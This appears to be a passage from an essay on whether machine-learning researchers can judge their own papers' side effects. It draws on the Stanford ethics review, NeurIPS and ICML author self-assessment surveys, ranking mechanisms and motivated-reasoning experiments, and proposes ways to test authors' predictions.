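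In one of the first proposals, researchers planned to build models that interpret satellite images for work on sustainability. They wrote that authoritarian governments might use such models for mass surveillance, but argued that their project would add little to this danger because those governments could already collect the data they needed. The panel pointed out that this assumed a malicious user would find other datasets more attractive, and suggested that the researchers gather evidence on how people in each area were already under surveillance. This was more scrutiny than such claims usually get at a conference, but the panel did not require a reply, so nobody had to find out whether the claim was true.

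The panel pressed harder on a large project to build AI tutors. It asked what would make the system help teachers instead of replacing them, and how the researchers would stop it from concentrating on the students who were easiest to retain. The researchers committed to designing the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room, testing it with diverse groups of students, and working with experts on educational equity. The first commitment is a design constraint that would be very hard to add to a finished system.

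### What the Stanford review achieved

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It required a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41.

For 26 of the 35 small proposals, panel members raised at least one issue that the researchers had not mentioned. Some of these issues were probably minor, since people asked for criticism will usually find some. But the panel also focused on different issues from the researchers, who most often wrote about whether their data represented everyone it should. Panel members most often raised harms to particular groups, which they mentioned for 11 proposals and the researchers for 7.

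Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey afterwards. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent felt it had influenced the design of their project. That figure is rough because so few people responded, and the published version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent. Among those who had to respond to the panel, 67 percent said the review had influenced their design.

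The interviews give a better idea of what "influenced" meant. Of 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change they had made. One team was considering turning its whole project, on buildings that support people's well-being, into a study of how to protect privacy in such systems. Six expected to change something but were too early in their projects to say what, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher thought the panel's comments could have changed the project if the team had not already had its data.

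All these figures come from researchers' own accounts. Bernstein and colleagues did not know what the projects would have looked like without the review. Some participants had chosen the grant program partly because it included a review, and those who found the review useful may have been more likely to answer the survey. Researchers who had thought hard about a risk might also reasonably say the review had influenced their project, even if they had not changed its design.

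Later accounts describe the review's growth, but not how often it changes research. Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding by November 2024. In one case, researchers who wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised from the examples in the instructions that others could use their tool to design poisons. The panel encouraged them to go beyond their initial safeguards. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel for help. In response, the panel developed a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

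HAI still required the review in 2026. Its call for proposals, Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, lists the panel's recommendation among the criteria for grants of up to $75,000. The workload is manageable because the panel sees only proposals that have passed the merit review. Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026) reports a round in which 272 teams applied and 29 received money. A conference with thousands of submissions would need far more people. In *Looking Beyond the IRB* (2025), Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, who include two of the review's founders, worry that a larger version could become a perfunctory "ethics checklist".

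### Timing and leverage

The Stanford panel has two advantages over a conference reviewer. It speaks to researchers before they have done most of the work, and they can't spend the grant until they have answered. Criticism came too late to be of much use to the researcher who had already collected the data, or to the authors whose work NeurIPS rejected in 2021 because they had no time to make the changes, though both might have accepted it.

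However, the panel also loses its leverage once HAI releases the money, which it does on the basis of a promise. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for brief updates in the researchers' annual reports, but published no figures on how many kept their commitments. Researchers could therefore be dropping concessions as often at Stanford as at ICLR. The European Research Council has a stronger arrangement. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants list the ethical issues in their own proposals and outside experts then screen many of those proposals. For projects with complex issues, according to Waeiss and colleagues, the researchers' commitments become part of the grant contract.

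Comparing the four in 16 Stanford researchers who named a concrete change with the 17 percent of ICLR resubmissions doesn't show that early review works slightly better. For the ICLR figure, Nishi and colleagues compared only documents, while the Stanford figure is based entirely on what researchers said. The ICLR study also covers only papers that a reviewer had objected to and the conference had not accepted, whereas the Stanford interviews include many projects that the panel passed without asking for a response. A funder could run a much better test by sending a random half of its successful proposals to a panel, then having people who don't know which proposals went to the panel compare each one with the resulting papers.

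Reviewing capability side effects early also has a drawback. Before a project starts, researchers can still choose a different method or plan to keep part of it private, but they don't yet know how well the method will work or whether it will work on anything else. They know much more once they have results, but by then they have usually decided what to publish.

The Stanford panel hasn't tried to deal with this, since its list of common risks has no entry for capability gains either. But its original instructions asked researchers to consider what happens when "a company outside of your control decides to replicate" their work. A funder could ask the same question at the start and again when the results come in, before the researchers decide what to release.

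## How well authors predict the fate of their own papers

Authors rarely include predictions that could turn out right or wrong in their impact statements and replies to reviewers, so it is hard to tell from these whether they judge their own work well. Machine-learning researchers were asked for such predictions in two surveys. The questions were about acceptance and merit, not capability side effects, but the thousands of self-assessments can be compared with what happened afterwards.

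### A 70 percent chance

In June 2021, four days after the paper deadline, NeurIPS asked its authors to estimate the probability that the conference would accept each of their submissions. The organisers noted in the question that NeurIPS had accepted about 21 percent of submissions over the previous four years. They promised that no reviewer or co-author would see the answers.

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024), in *How do authors’ perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors’ perceptions*, report 9,907 answers from authors asked to estimate their NeurIPS papers' chance of acceptance, covering 6,278 of the 9,034 submissions. The median estimate was 70 percent, while NeurIPS accepted 25.8 percent of submissions. Authors put the chance at 100 percent in more than one answer in twenty, and below 40 percent in fewer than 15 percent of answers.

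When authors gave their paper a 35 percent chance of acceptance or less, NeurIPS accepted it about as often as they expected. Above 35 percent, their estimates had no relation to the outcome, so a paper given a 90 percent chance was on average no more likely to be accepted than one given a 50 percent chance.

Only about a quarter of the possible answers came in, and optimists may have been more willing to reply. But 27 percent of the answers were about papers that NeurIPS later accepted, close to the overall rate, so the authors who answered don't seem to have had unusually good or bad papers. Rastogi and colleagues also worry that some authors exaggerated in case their answers leaked to a reviewer. That could explain part of the gap, though many authors would have had to exaggerate to move the median from 25 to 70. Overconfidence is a common finding in other settings. They cite an earlier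 survey at an engineering education conference in which 75 percent of authors rated their paper above the reviewers' average.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. An author who gives ten papers a 70 percent chance each, and gets seven accepted, is well calibrated. An author who gives every paper the conference's average acceptance rate is also well calibrated, but those estimates don't show which papers are better.

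The Brier score penalises both kinds of failure. For each prediction, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected) and square it, then average over all predictions. Zero is perfect. Suppose an author submits four papers and the conference accepts one of them:

| The author's estimates | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every paper | (0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 4 | 0.39 |
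| 50% for every paper | (0.5² + 3 × 0.5²) / 4 | 0.25 |
| 25% for every paper | (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 | 0.19 |
| 90% for the accepted paper, 10% for the others | (0.1² + 3 × 0.1²) / 4 | 0.01 |

The NeurIPS authors' results resembled those in the first row. The 2022 preprint of the survey, *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, gives average scores of 0.40 for men and 0.44 for women. Authors whom NeurIPS had invited to review scored 0.36, and those it had invited to supervise reviewers scored 0.33, a difference that was not statistically significant. All four groups would have scored better by writing 50 percent for every paper. Even the people who help run the review process, and have seen many good papers fail, overestimated their own papers' chances.

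Acceptance can be forecast. *PaperScorer* (2026) presents AI models that estimate the chance of acceptance from the paper alone, and their probabilities are well calibrated. These models have two advantages over authors, since they learned from a large number of past decisions, mostly at a different conference, and have no stake in the outcome. We can't tell from the comparison which advantage matters more.

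### Choosing between two papers

NeurIPS also asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution, and they did better at this. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted paper higher 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Perfect judges might not have done much better, because reviewers are inconsistent too. The two committees that NeurIPS compared that year reached different decisions on 23 percent of the papers they both reviewed.

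Rastogi and colleagues got very similar results when they ordered each author's papers by that author's estimated chances of acceptance. These estimates were mostly useless for comparing one author with another but had some use for comparing one author's papers, probably because people use the scale differently. A cautious author's 50 may mean the same as a confident author's 85, but this difference disappears when both estimates come from one person.

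Authors distinguished between a paper's merit and its chance of acceptance. In 7.4 percent of comparisons, they considered one paper better but thought reviewers were more likely to accept the other.

When two people had co-written the same two papers and both ranked them, they disagreed on the order 32 percent of the time, almost as often as authors disagreed with the conference. Rastogi and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that each paper has a single true quality that its authors know. It is also a reason to be wary of joint impact statements, because co-authors may well disagree about side effects too, and a joint statement will hide this.

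### The ICML 2023 ranking experiment

ICML ran a similar survey in January 2023, immediately after its own deadline. Su, Zhang and colleagues asked authors with more than one submission to rank their papers by perceived quality, with ties allowed, and told them the rankings would not affect any decision (*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, 2024). 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers, about 40 percent of the conference's submissions.

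Reviewers agreed only slightly with the authors' rankings. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the papers that authors ranked highest an average of 4.80 and those ranked lowest an average of 4.50. ICML accepted about 38 percent of the top-ranked papers and 26 percent of the bottom-ranked ones.

The authors seem to have known how weak the relation between their rankings and the scores would be. The survey asked for the probability that their lowest-ranked paper would get an average score at least as high as their highest-ranked one. The mean answer was 36.6 percent, and it happened to 42.2 percent of authors. They were a little overconfident in their rankings, but the error was much smaller than at NeurIPS. One reason may be that the question is easier, since an author with no idea would say about 50 percent and not be far off. It may also leave less room for wishful thinking, because both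 papers belong to the same author.

### Sixteen months of citations

Reviewers' scores are a poor measure of a paper's later impact. In the follow-up study *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) counted the citations that the ranked papers received between July 2023 and November 2024. They kept only papers they could find under nearly the same title and author list. This excluded about two fifths of the papers and two fifths of the authors, leaving 1,527 papers by 797 authors. Papers that their authors renamed after a rejection, or never posted, could easily drop out.

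Top-ranked papers received 19.99 citations on average, twice as many as bottom-ranked ones. The ratio was about the same for accepted and rejected papers. Su and colleagues also sorted each author's papers by review score to see whether reviewers could pick out the influential ones as well as the authors could.

| How the papers were sorted | Accepted: highest | Accepted: lowest | Rejected: highest | Rejected: lowest |
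|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Review scores before authors replied | 23.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Review scores after authors replied | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Only the authors' rankings produced statistically significant differences, and Su and colleagues conclude that self-rankings predict citations better than review scores do. For accepted papers, this conclusion depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first among their submissions, but reviewers scored it below the others. The comparison included 280 authors, so this paper adds at least 3.5 citations to whichever average it falls into. Without it, the authors' rankings would lose their advantage among accepted papers, since the gap would be about 10 citations for their rankings and 11 for the later review scores. Among rejected papers, no single paper has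 that much influence, and the authors' rankings still do much better.

The difference in median citations is also smaller than the difference in average citations. Accepted papers had a median of 8 citations when their author ranked them first and 6 when their author ranked them last. For rejected papers, the medians were 3 and 2. Most of the twofold difference in the average comes from a few very successful papers.

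Authors were fairly good at spotting which of their papers would be highly cited. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 came first in at least one author's ranking and 5 came last in at least one, with one paper in both counts. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most rankings were short and a large share of all papers came first in someone's list. If rankings were random and without ties, 797 authors would put at most 52 percent of all papers first, or 11 or 12 of the 22. By comparison, 14 of the 22 had the highest initial review score among an author's submissions, and ICML had accepted 15.

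### Did authors know, or did they help?

Authors may promote their favorite papers more, which could produce the citations that their rankings seem to predict. Su and colleagues found that authors had posted their top-ranked and bottom-ranked papers online an average of only four days apart. The rankings still predicted citations after the researchers removed authors' citations of their own work. Each comparison was between papers by the same person, which removed differences in fame and most differences in subject.

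Su and colleagues also looked at the first two months after the conference opened, when top-ranked papers were already ahead in citations by a factor of more than two. They argue that this was too soon for publicity at the conference to have led people to write new papers citing the top-ranked ones. That is a good argument against the conference publicity explanation, but it doesn't rule out earlier promotion, or the effect of a year of talks, follow-up papers and well-maintained code.

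Some authors also had more than foresight to go on. More than a quarter of the submissions were online before the deadline, so their authors might already have noticed who was interested. Low-ranked papers were more likely to be resubmissions that another conference had rejected, so authors may have learned some of what they knew about their weaker papers from earlier reviewers.

The evidence from software is more relevant to capability, because a star on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and mark projects with stars, at least suggests that somebody might want to run the method. Top-ranked accepted papers had an average of 755 stars and bottom-ranked ones 347. For rejected papers the averages were 90 and 33. However, only 232 authors had enough matching projects to be included, and giving a star takes little effort.

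### Why a ranking is harder to inflate

If a conference asks authors to grade their own papers, and uses the grades, every author has a reason to give every paper top marks. A ranking doesn't allow this, because moving one paper up moves another down. Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania built a method on this idea, called the Isotonic Mechanism, and analysed it in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism* (2022). It replaces the reviewers' scores with the closest set of scores that agrees with the author's ranking. Written out, it chooses adjusted scores r₁, r₂, … to minimise

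(y₁ − r₁)² + (y₂ − r₂)² + …

where the y's are the reviewers' scores, on the condition that no paper ends up below one that the author ranked lower.

Suppose reviewers give an author's two papers an 8 and a 4, and both scores are right. If the author ranks the papers honestly, the scores don't change. If the author reverses the ranking, the mechanism averages the scores and both papers get a 6. The author can move points between the papers but can't raise their total, which is 12 either way.

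Whether lying benefits the author then depends on what the author wants. If the value of a score is its square, so that going from 7 to 8 is worth more than going from 4 to 5, honesty gives 64 + 16 = 80 and lying gives 36 + 36 = 72. Su proves that honesty is the author's best strategy whenever value rises at least as fast at high scores as at low ones (a convex function), provided that the author knows the true order and reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper. He also proves that only questions based on comparisons can guarantee honesty for all such authors. No informative question can guarantee honesty from an author with a single paper.

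Now suppose the conference accepts every paper with a score of at least 6, and the author only wants as many acceptances as possible. The author gets two papers accepted by lying about the ranking, but only one by being honest. Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su (2023) point out in *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* that, under the Isotonic Mechanism, such an author with one outstanding paper and several borderline ones should rank the outstanding paper last, so that its score raises the others' scores. They propose reviewing an author's papers in the order the author ranks them, and possibly stopping when one does badly. An author who ranks a weak paper first then risks the strong one not being reviewed.

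Past conference data suggest that the problem affects acceptance but not prizes. In *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2026) found that the chance of a best paper award rose faster and faster as scores increased, as the theory requires, while the chance of acceptance levelled off. They also prove that if each author can nominate only one paper, the theory requires only that a higher score is never worse for the author.

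### When the ranking counts

All the evidence that rankings are informative comes from authors who knew their rankings would not affect any decisions. In the 2023 survey, 59.4 percent of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if ICML used it for decisions, and the other 40.6 percent were unsure or said they probably would not.

ICML began using rankings in 2026. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that ICML compares each paper's review score with its adjusted score and, if the difference is large, tells the area chair, the senior reviewer in charge of the paper. The area chair can then look at the reviews again or find another reviewer. ICML doesn't reveal whether the authors thought the paper better or worse than the reviewers did, so a low ranking can't directly count against the paper. Participation is optional, and an author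 who ranks all their papers equally doesn't affect the scores.

In *Rejoinder* (May 2026), Su, Zhang and colleagues answered other researchers' comments on the 2023 experiment and accepted that authors might behave differently once rankings had consequences. Authors might favour papers on which they are first author. A professor might raise the ranking of a paper by a student who is about to look for a job. An author might rank a safe paper low to help a borderline one, or submit extra papers of little value to change the ranking. Because the big conferences are held every year, authors could also learn what works by trial and error, and copy one another.

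Su and colleagues therefore recommend starting with low-stakes uses and introducing them at random or in stages, so researchers can see how behaviour changes. They also note that a proof of honesty is of little use if authors don't understand it or want something it left out. This advice is sensible, and more cautious than the citation study. Weijie Su invented the mechanism, co-wrote the experiments that support it and was integrity chair of ICML 2026, so an independent test would be useful.

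### From merit to side effects

Authors seem to have some idea which of their papers matter more, but a poor idea of how well any of them will do. There are a few reasons to hesitate before applying this directly to capability side effects and asking authors for rankings instead of statements.

Acceptance and citations don't measure capability gains. A paper that exposes a flaw in a popular benchmark can collect hundreds of citations without improving any AI system, and a company can adopt a training trick from an obscure paper without ever mentioning it. A ranking by merit may help predict capability side effects, since useful methods tend to attract both citations and users, but nobody appears to have tested this.

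The overestimate at NeurIPS doesn't show whether authors would overrate or underrate their work's side effects either. If they overrate how much other people will value their work, they would probably overrate its side effects too. If they lean towards the answer they want, safety researchers would probably underrate side effects. Both could happen at once, and the errors might partly cancel.

A ranking also doesn't show how large each paper's effect is, which someone deciding whether to publish a particular method needs to know. An author whose papers are all harmless could submit the same ranking as an author whose papers all speed up AI. One way around this would be to include a few well-known papers in the list, such as a widely adopted training method and a minor improvement to one, and ask where the new paper falls. In their comments on the ICML experiment, Yoshua Bengio and Dinghuai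 Zhang similarly proposed asking authors to judge papers on several scales, including long-term impact. The rejoinder also credits them with the idea that authors submitting to journals could compare a new paper with their own earlier ones.

### How to test it

A conference could use much the same survey to test how well authors rank the side effects of their papers. After the deadline, it would ask authors with at least two papers which one would do the most to make AI systems cheaper or more capable outside its stated aim. Co-authors would answer separately, and ties would have to be rare, because authors could otherwise avoid ranking their papers by calling all the effects equally negligible. Authors would also rank their papers by merit, since a successful prediction might otherwise only mean that they had picked their best paper again.

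The survey should ask authors for one prediction that can be scored, such as the probability that, within two years, an independent group will report using the method to cut training costs by at least 10 percent on a task the paper did not cover. Researchers could then calculate a Brier score and check whether authors' probabilities were too high or too low, and by how much.

Measuring the outcomes would cost the most. Independent engineers would need to run each method on standard tasks with the same amount of computing power, preferably at two or more scales, since some methods help much more in large training runs. Researchers would also need records of which methods appear in public code and in the technical reports of new models. Companies would have to say in confidence which methods they had tried, and some would refuse. To estimate counterfactual impact, researchers would have to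 search for other groups that published nearly the same idea at about the same time.

Recruiting enough authors is a smaller problem. If authors could pick the paper with the larger side effect 60 percent of the time, about 200 clear comparisons would reliably distinguish this from guessing. But most papers probably have no measurable side effect. If one in ten does, only 18 percent of randomly chosen pairs would have exactly one such paper, so the survey would need about 1,100 authors with a pair each. ICML got 1,342 rankings in 2023, but losing two fifths of them, as the citation study did, would leave too few. The researchers should therefore arrange to follow the papers from the start.

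The conference should also ask experts who had no part in the work to read the papers and rank the same pairs. If authors do better than the experts, they know something that isn't in the text, and their predictions are worth asking for. If authors do worse, mainly on papers meant to make AI safer, that would be much better evidence of motivated reasoning than an optimistic impact statement. The conference could also tell a random half of the authors that an ethics panel will see their rankings, then compare the two halves.

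## Experiments on self-serving judgement, and why researchers overlook consequences

An impact statement shows what authors concluded but not how they reached those conclusions. Psychologists study motivated reasoning directly by giving people a stake in an answer and testing whether the stake changes how they judge the evidence. The participants were mostly students judging lawsuits or their own personalities, so the results apply only by analogy to how researchers judge their own papers. The results do suggest where authors are most likely to fool themselves and what might prevent it.

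### What people can talk themselves into

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes people who want the right answer, whatever it is, from people who want a particular answer. Both search their memories for relevant facts and rules, but people who want a particular answer mostly find facts that support it. They don't notice that their search was selective, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda takes from other psychologists.

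People can't believe whatever they want, though. According to Kunda, they need a justification that they think would persuade a neutral observer, and if they can't construct one, they accept the unwelcome answer. In one experiment, participants had to describe a boring task as very enjoyable and exciting. On a scale from −5 to 5, opinions of the task started at about −0.45, and the people who had praised it rated it 1.35. Praising the task had led them to like it a little, but much less than they had claimed.

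Authors who want to believe that their paper adds little to capability also need a justification. They will struggle to find one if the paper shows that a method halves the cost of training any model. They can much more easily argue that another group would soon have published the same thing, or that no company will bother to use it. For example, an author can remember a rival's workshop talk on a similar method but forget that an engineer asked for the code. So motivated reasoning should distort judgements about replaceability and uptake more than judgements about what the method does.

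Vague questions, such as whether a paper has "societal consequences", also leave more room for self-serving judgement. Kunda cites experiments in which people were especially likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits, and less likely to do so when they had to use a specific definition. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side, especially when they had more background information about the dispute.

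People who expect to justify a judgement to others are less prone to several biases. In two of the studies that Kunda reviews, telling people before they saw the evidence that they would have to do this reduced bias, but telling them afterwards, just before they gave their judgement, had no effect. This suggests that a conference or funder should tell researchers at the start of a project that they will have to defend their account of its consequences, although a laboratory task is a poor model of a year's work.

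Since the 1970s, critics have objected that people may reach flattering conclusions just because those conclusions fit what they already believe. Someone who usually passes exams has good reason to blame a failure on an unusually hard exam. Kunda answers with experiments in which people changed their attitudes only when they felt uneasy and couldn't blame the unease on something else. That result is hard to explain without a motive. There is no comparable evidence about impact statements, and a safety researcher who has read a hundred harmless safety papers could expect the next one to be harmless without feeling any unease.

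### Two readers of the same lawsuit

Experimenters can avoid much of this objection by assigning each person a reason to want a particular answer. The economist David Autor describes a well-known example from 1995 in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and earned a dollar if the guess was within $5,000. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and paid legal fees for every five minutes they took.

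Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony. Others learned it only after reading it and making their guesses, so the second group couldn't read it as partisans. Pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review this and related studies and conclude that self-serving bias comes from selective evaluation of information.

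Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their sides first, but the effect was much smaller. A statistical comparison favoured no effect over an effect of the original size. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, partly because participants' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the drop in settlements. That seems generous, because the replication supports the idea that taking a side changes how people weigh evidence but leaves it doubtful that this often prevents a settlement.

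*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a later version of the experiment, designed to remove the bias. The researchers randomly assigned 98 business students to sides and asked half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Motorcyclist's guess minus driver's guess, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
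| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

These differences are large but come from a small experiment, in which 17 of 26 pairs settled without the list and 22 of 23 with it. The instructions may also have given away part of the answer, because they told motorcyclists that awards are often lower than they expect, and drivers that awards are often higher. But in earlier work, Babcock and colleagues found that telling people about the bias made no difference. People expected the other side to be biased and thought themselves immune. So making the list probably helped, though Hippel and Hoeppner's replication covered only the 1995 experiment.

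An author could similarly write down the best reasons to expect a paper to make AI more capable before judging whether it will. This task is narrower than writing a balanced statement, and harder to complete with generalities.

### Seeing bias in other people

Many people share the bargainers' belief in their own immunity. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly eight well-known biases affected them and the average American, on a scale from 1 to 9. They gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

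In another study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that most people do this, and Pronin and colleagues asked how their ratings would compare with objective measures. Only 19 of the 79 (24 percent) thought they had rated themselves too highly. Most of the rest thought their ratings were accurate, and some thought they had been too modest.

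Many of the students who rated themselves better than average may have been right. If about half of the 91 students really were better than average, about 45 could truthfully say so, which leaves about 34 who were mistaken. So about 34 students should have admitted a bias, and 19 did. This is still a blind spot, but a smaller one than the 24 percent suggests.

Pronin and colleagues also gave 20 pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence. They told one randomly chosen student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the supposedly successful student considered the test more valid than their partner did. Students in those pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test more than their own, by 4.30 to 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference was not statistically significant on a second question, which asked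 about a "self-protective" tendency.

FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt, from 2021, to replicate *The Bias Blind Spot*, and records the outcome as mixed. The main finding replicated well, with people rating themselves as less biased than others by about one standard deviation, a large effect. But they also rated themselves as having fewer ordinary shortcomings, such as procrastination, where the original study had found no difference. The replication didn't include the fake test.

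A warning about motivated reasoning in a conference's instructions would therefore probably have little effect, because most authors would agree with it but think it applied to other people.

### Twenty computer scientists

Many researchers may never weigh the evidence at all. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had seen such consequences from their own research. Yet none routinely looked for them in advance. Ten said they didn't spend enough time considering them, and another four said they spent none. They mostly considered them when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it.

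The researchers' most common explanations for not considering the consequences of their work were that they had no method for doing so and no time. One assistant professor said they did not want to stop and think because "I want to keep going [...] to get the results". Several junior researchers relied on their supervisors to notice problems, while several professors believed that students had learned to handle them in ethics courses. Others trusted the university ethics board, although the American rules for these boards exclude effects on society at large from their review.

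Some interviewees gave reasons for not worrying. A professor who works on language processing told Do and colleagues that her research aimed to mitigate an existing problem, so "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". A safety researcher could easily think the same, even about a method that works just as well for other purposes.

Another interviewee thought that anyone wanting to mass-produce fake news would probably choose a different model. This resembles the "only an improvement" argument in the 2020 impact statements, and it may well be true. But researchers can badly misjudge how much attention their work will get. One of the 20 interviewees had released a demonstration expecting few people to try it, and the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail.

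Do and colleagues conclude that many researchers "unintentionally deflect" responsibility. The interviews are good evidence that researchers deflect it, but they can't show whether those researchers also deceive themselves. For example, a researcher whose prototypes rarely leave the laboratory may be right to expect few consequences. The invitation mentioned the goal of helping researchers anticipate consequences, so people with no interest in the subject were probably less likely to accept. Researchers in general may therefore think about consequences even less than the interviewees did. The interviewees' examples were mostly about harms such as surveillance and offensive content, not about making AI more capable.

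Do and colleagues chose interviewees in applied fields, all with industry experience, yet the interviewees tended to play down the reach of their work. NeurIPS authors, by contrast, greatly overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance. The contrast is only suggestive of self-serving judgement, because the two groups were different people answering different questions. The evidence would be stronger if the same people had made both mistakes.

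Do and colleagues compare their findings with a list of causes that the sociologist Robert Merton drew up in 1936. The list includes ignorance and what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the intended result so much that they don't consider any others. These people haven't formed a belief about side effects and might answer candidly if asked, although their behavior can look like motivated reasoning. Most of the 20 researchers seem to fit this description better than motivated reasoning.

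### Aids to anticipation

Designers have produced decks of cards to help people think about a technology's effects, including the Envisioning Cards and the Tarot Cards of Tech. None of the 20 researchers reported using either. Do and colleagues think such tools often suit product teams better than researchers and take a lot of time and effort. Interviewees asked for checklists, model papers and collections of past mistakes. The last two seem more promising than checklists, given how little the NeurIPS checklist requires.

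A language model could make up for the lack of time by reading a draft and suggesting who else might use the method. This should be most useful to authors who have never considered the question. It may be less useful to authors with a stake in the answer, because they still decide which suggestions to take seriously, and the bargaining studies suggest that bias affects such decisions.

A conference could test this by randomly assigning volunteer authors to four groups. Before writing their statements, one group would get a language model's suggestions, another would list the best reasons to expect a capability gain, a third would do both, and the fourth would do neither. Experts who didn't know which group an author was in would then judge whether each statement identified the most important side effects. Counting the effects wouldn't be enough, because a language model can suggest fifty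 for any paper.

### Telling the explanations apart

Ignorance, lack of incentive and motivated reasoning predict different results when the conditions change.

| Change | If authors can't know | If they have no reason to try | If they favour a welcome answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn what rival groups are about to publish | Much more accurate | Little change | More accurate only where the facts are hard to explain away |
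| They answer in private and earn money for accuracy | Little change | Much more accurate | Still inclined to call their own work harmless |
| They judge a similar paper by strangers | No more accurate | No more accurate | Less inclined to call the work harmless |
| They first list reasons to expect a side effect | Little change | Somewhat more accurate | Less inclined to call their own work harmless |

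Private payment is useful because it removes the reasons to hurry and to hide something. The payment would need to be large enough to matter, since the bargainers stayed biased despite a bonus for accurate guesses. Kunda also points out that rewards for accuracy don't help people who lack a better way to reason, so authors who remain wrong after being paid may not know how to judge a side effect.

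"Harmless" is a sensible guess about most papers, and every mistake it produces will be in the same direction, so a steady tendency to give that answer doesn't prove motivated reasoning. Comparing authors' judgements of their own papers with their judgements of strangers' papers helps test for it, because the guess would be equally sensible for both.

A stricter version would pair research groups with similar papers and privately ask each group which of the two papers will do more for AI capability. If both groups name the other's paper, at least one is wrong. Among unbiased groups, this would happen about as often as both naming their own. If it happens much more often, groups may be playing down their own side effects.

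Authors might also rate their own paper's side effects as smaller because they know more about its flaws. To check, the experimenters could ask them which paper is better. If knowing the flaws explains the ratings, authors should be modest about both their paper's merit and its side effects. If they consistently rate their own paper as better but less consequential for capability, their judgement would be much harder to excuse.

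### Comparing the abstract with the impact statement

Researchers could also look for signs of motivated reasoning in existing papers by comparing each paper's abstract with its impact statement. Authors have an incentive to stress in the abstract how new and powerful their method is, but some then write in the impact statement that it adds little to what people could already do. The comparison would measure how much less novelty authors claim when they discuss harm.

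The researchers could start with Ashurst and colleagues' public data on the NeurIPS 2020 statements, drawing 300 papers at random from those whose statements mention at least one benefit and one harm. From each paper they would take the abstract, the sentences about benefits and the sentences about harms. They would then remove names and shuffle the 900 passages so that raters couldn't tell which belonged together.

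Two raters would score each passage on how much it implies that the paper lets people do new things, or do existing things better or more cheaply. A score of 0 would mean no change, 2 a clear improvement and 4 something previously impossible. Raters would also need a "can't tell" option, since a sentence such as "this could be used for surveillance" doesn't indicate how much the paper contributes. At two minutes per passage, the 1,800 ratings would take 60 hours. If a language model's scores closely matched the human ones, the model could rate the remaining papers.

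For example, the average scores might be 3.0 for abstracts, 2.6 for benefits and 1.4 for harms. The drop from 3.0 to 2.6 could mean that authors promote their work more in an abstract. The drop from 2.6 to 1.4 is more interesting because both scores come from the same short section about one method. The check needs separate scores for benefits and harms because comparing the abstract with the whole statement would confuse a more modest tone in the statement with bias.

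Some of that gap could be justified. A better image-recognition method might be a breakthrough for doctors but make no difference to a government that already has good enough surveillance software. So experts should read each paper without its impact statement and estimate its contribution to the same benefits and harms. Only the part of the gap that doesn't appear in the experts' estimates would count against the authors.

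None of the large studies of NeurIPS broader impact statements, by Ashurst, Nanayakkara, Liu and their colleagues, compared how novel researchers said their work was in the statement with how novel they said it was in the abstract.

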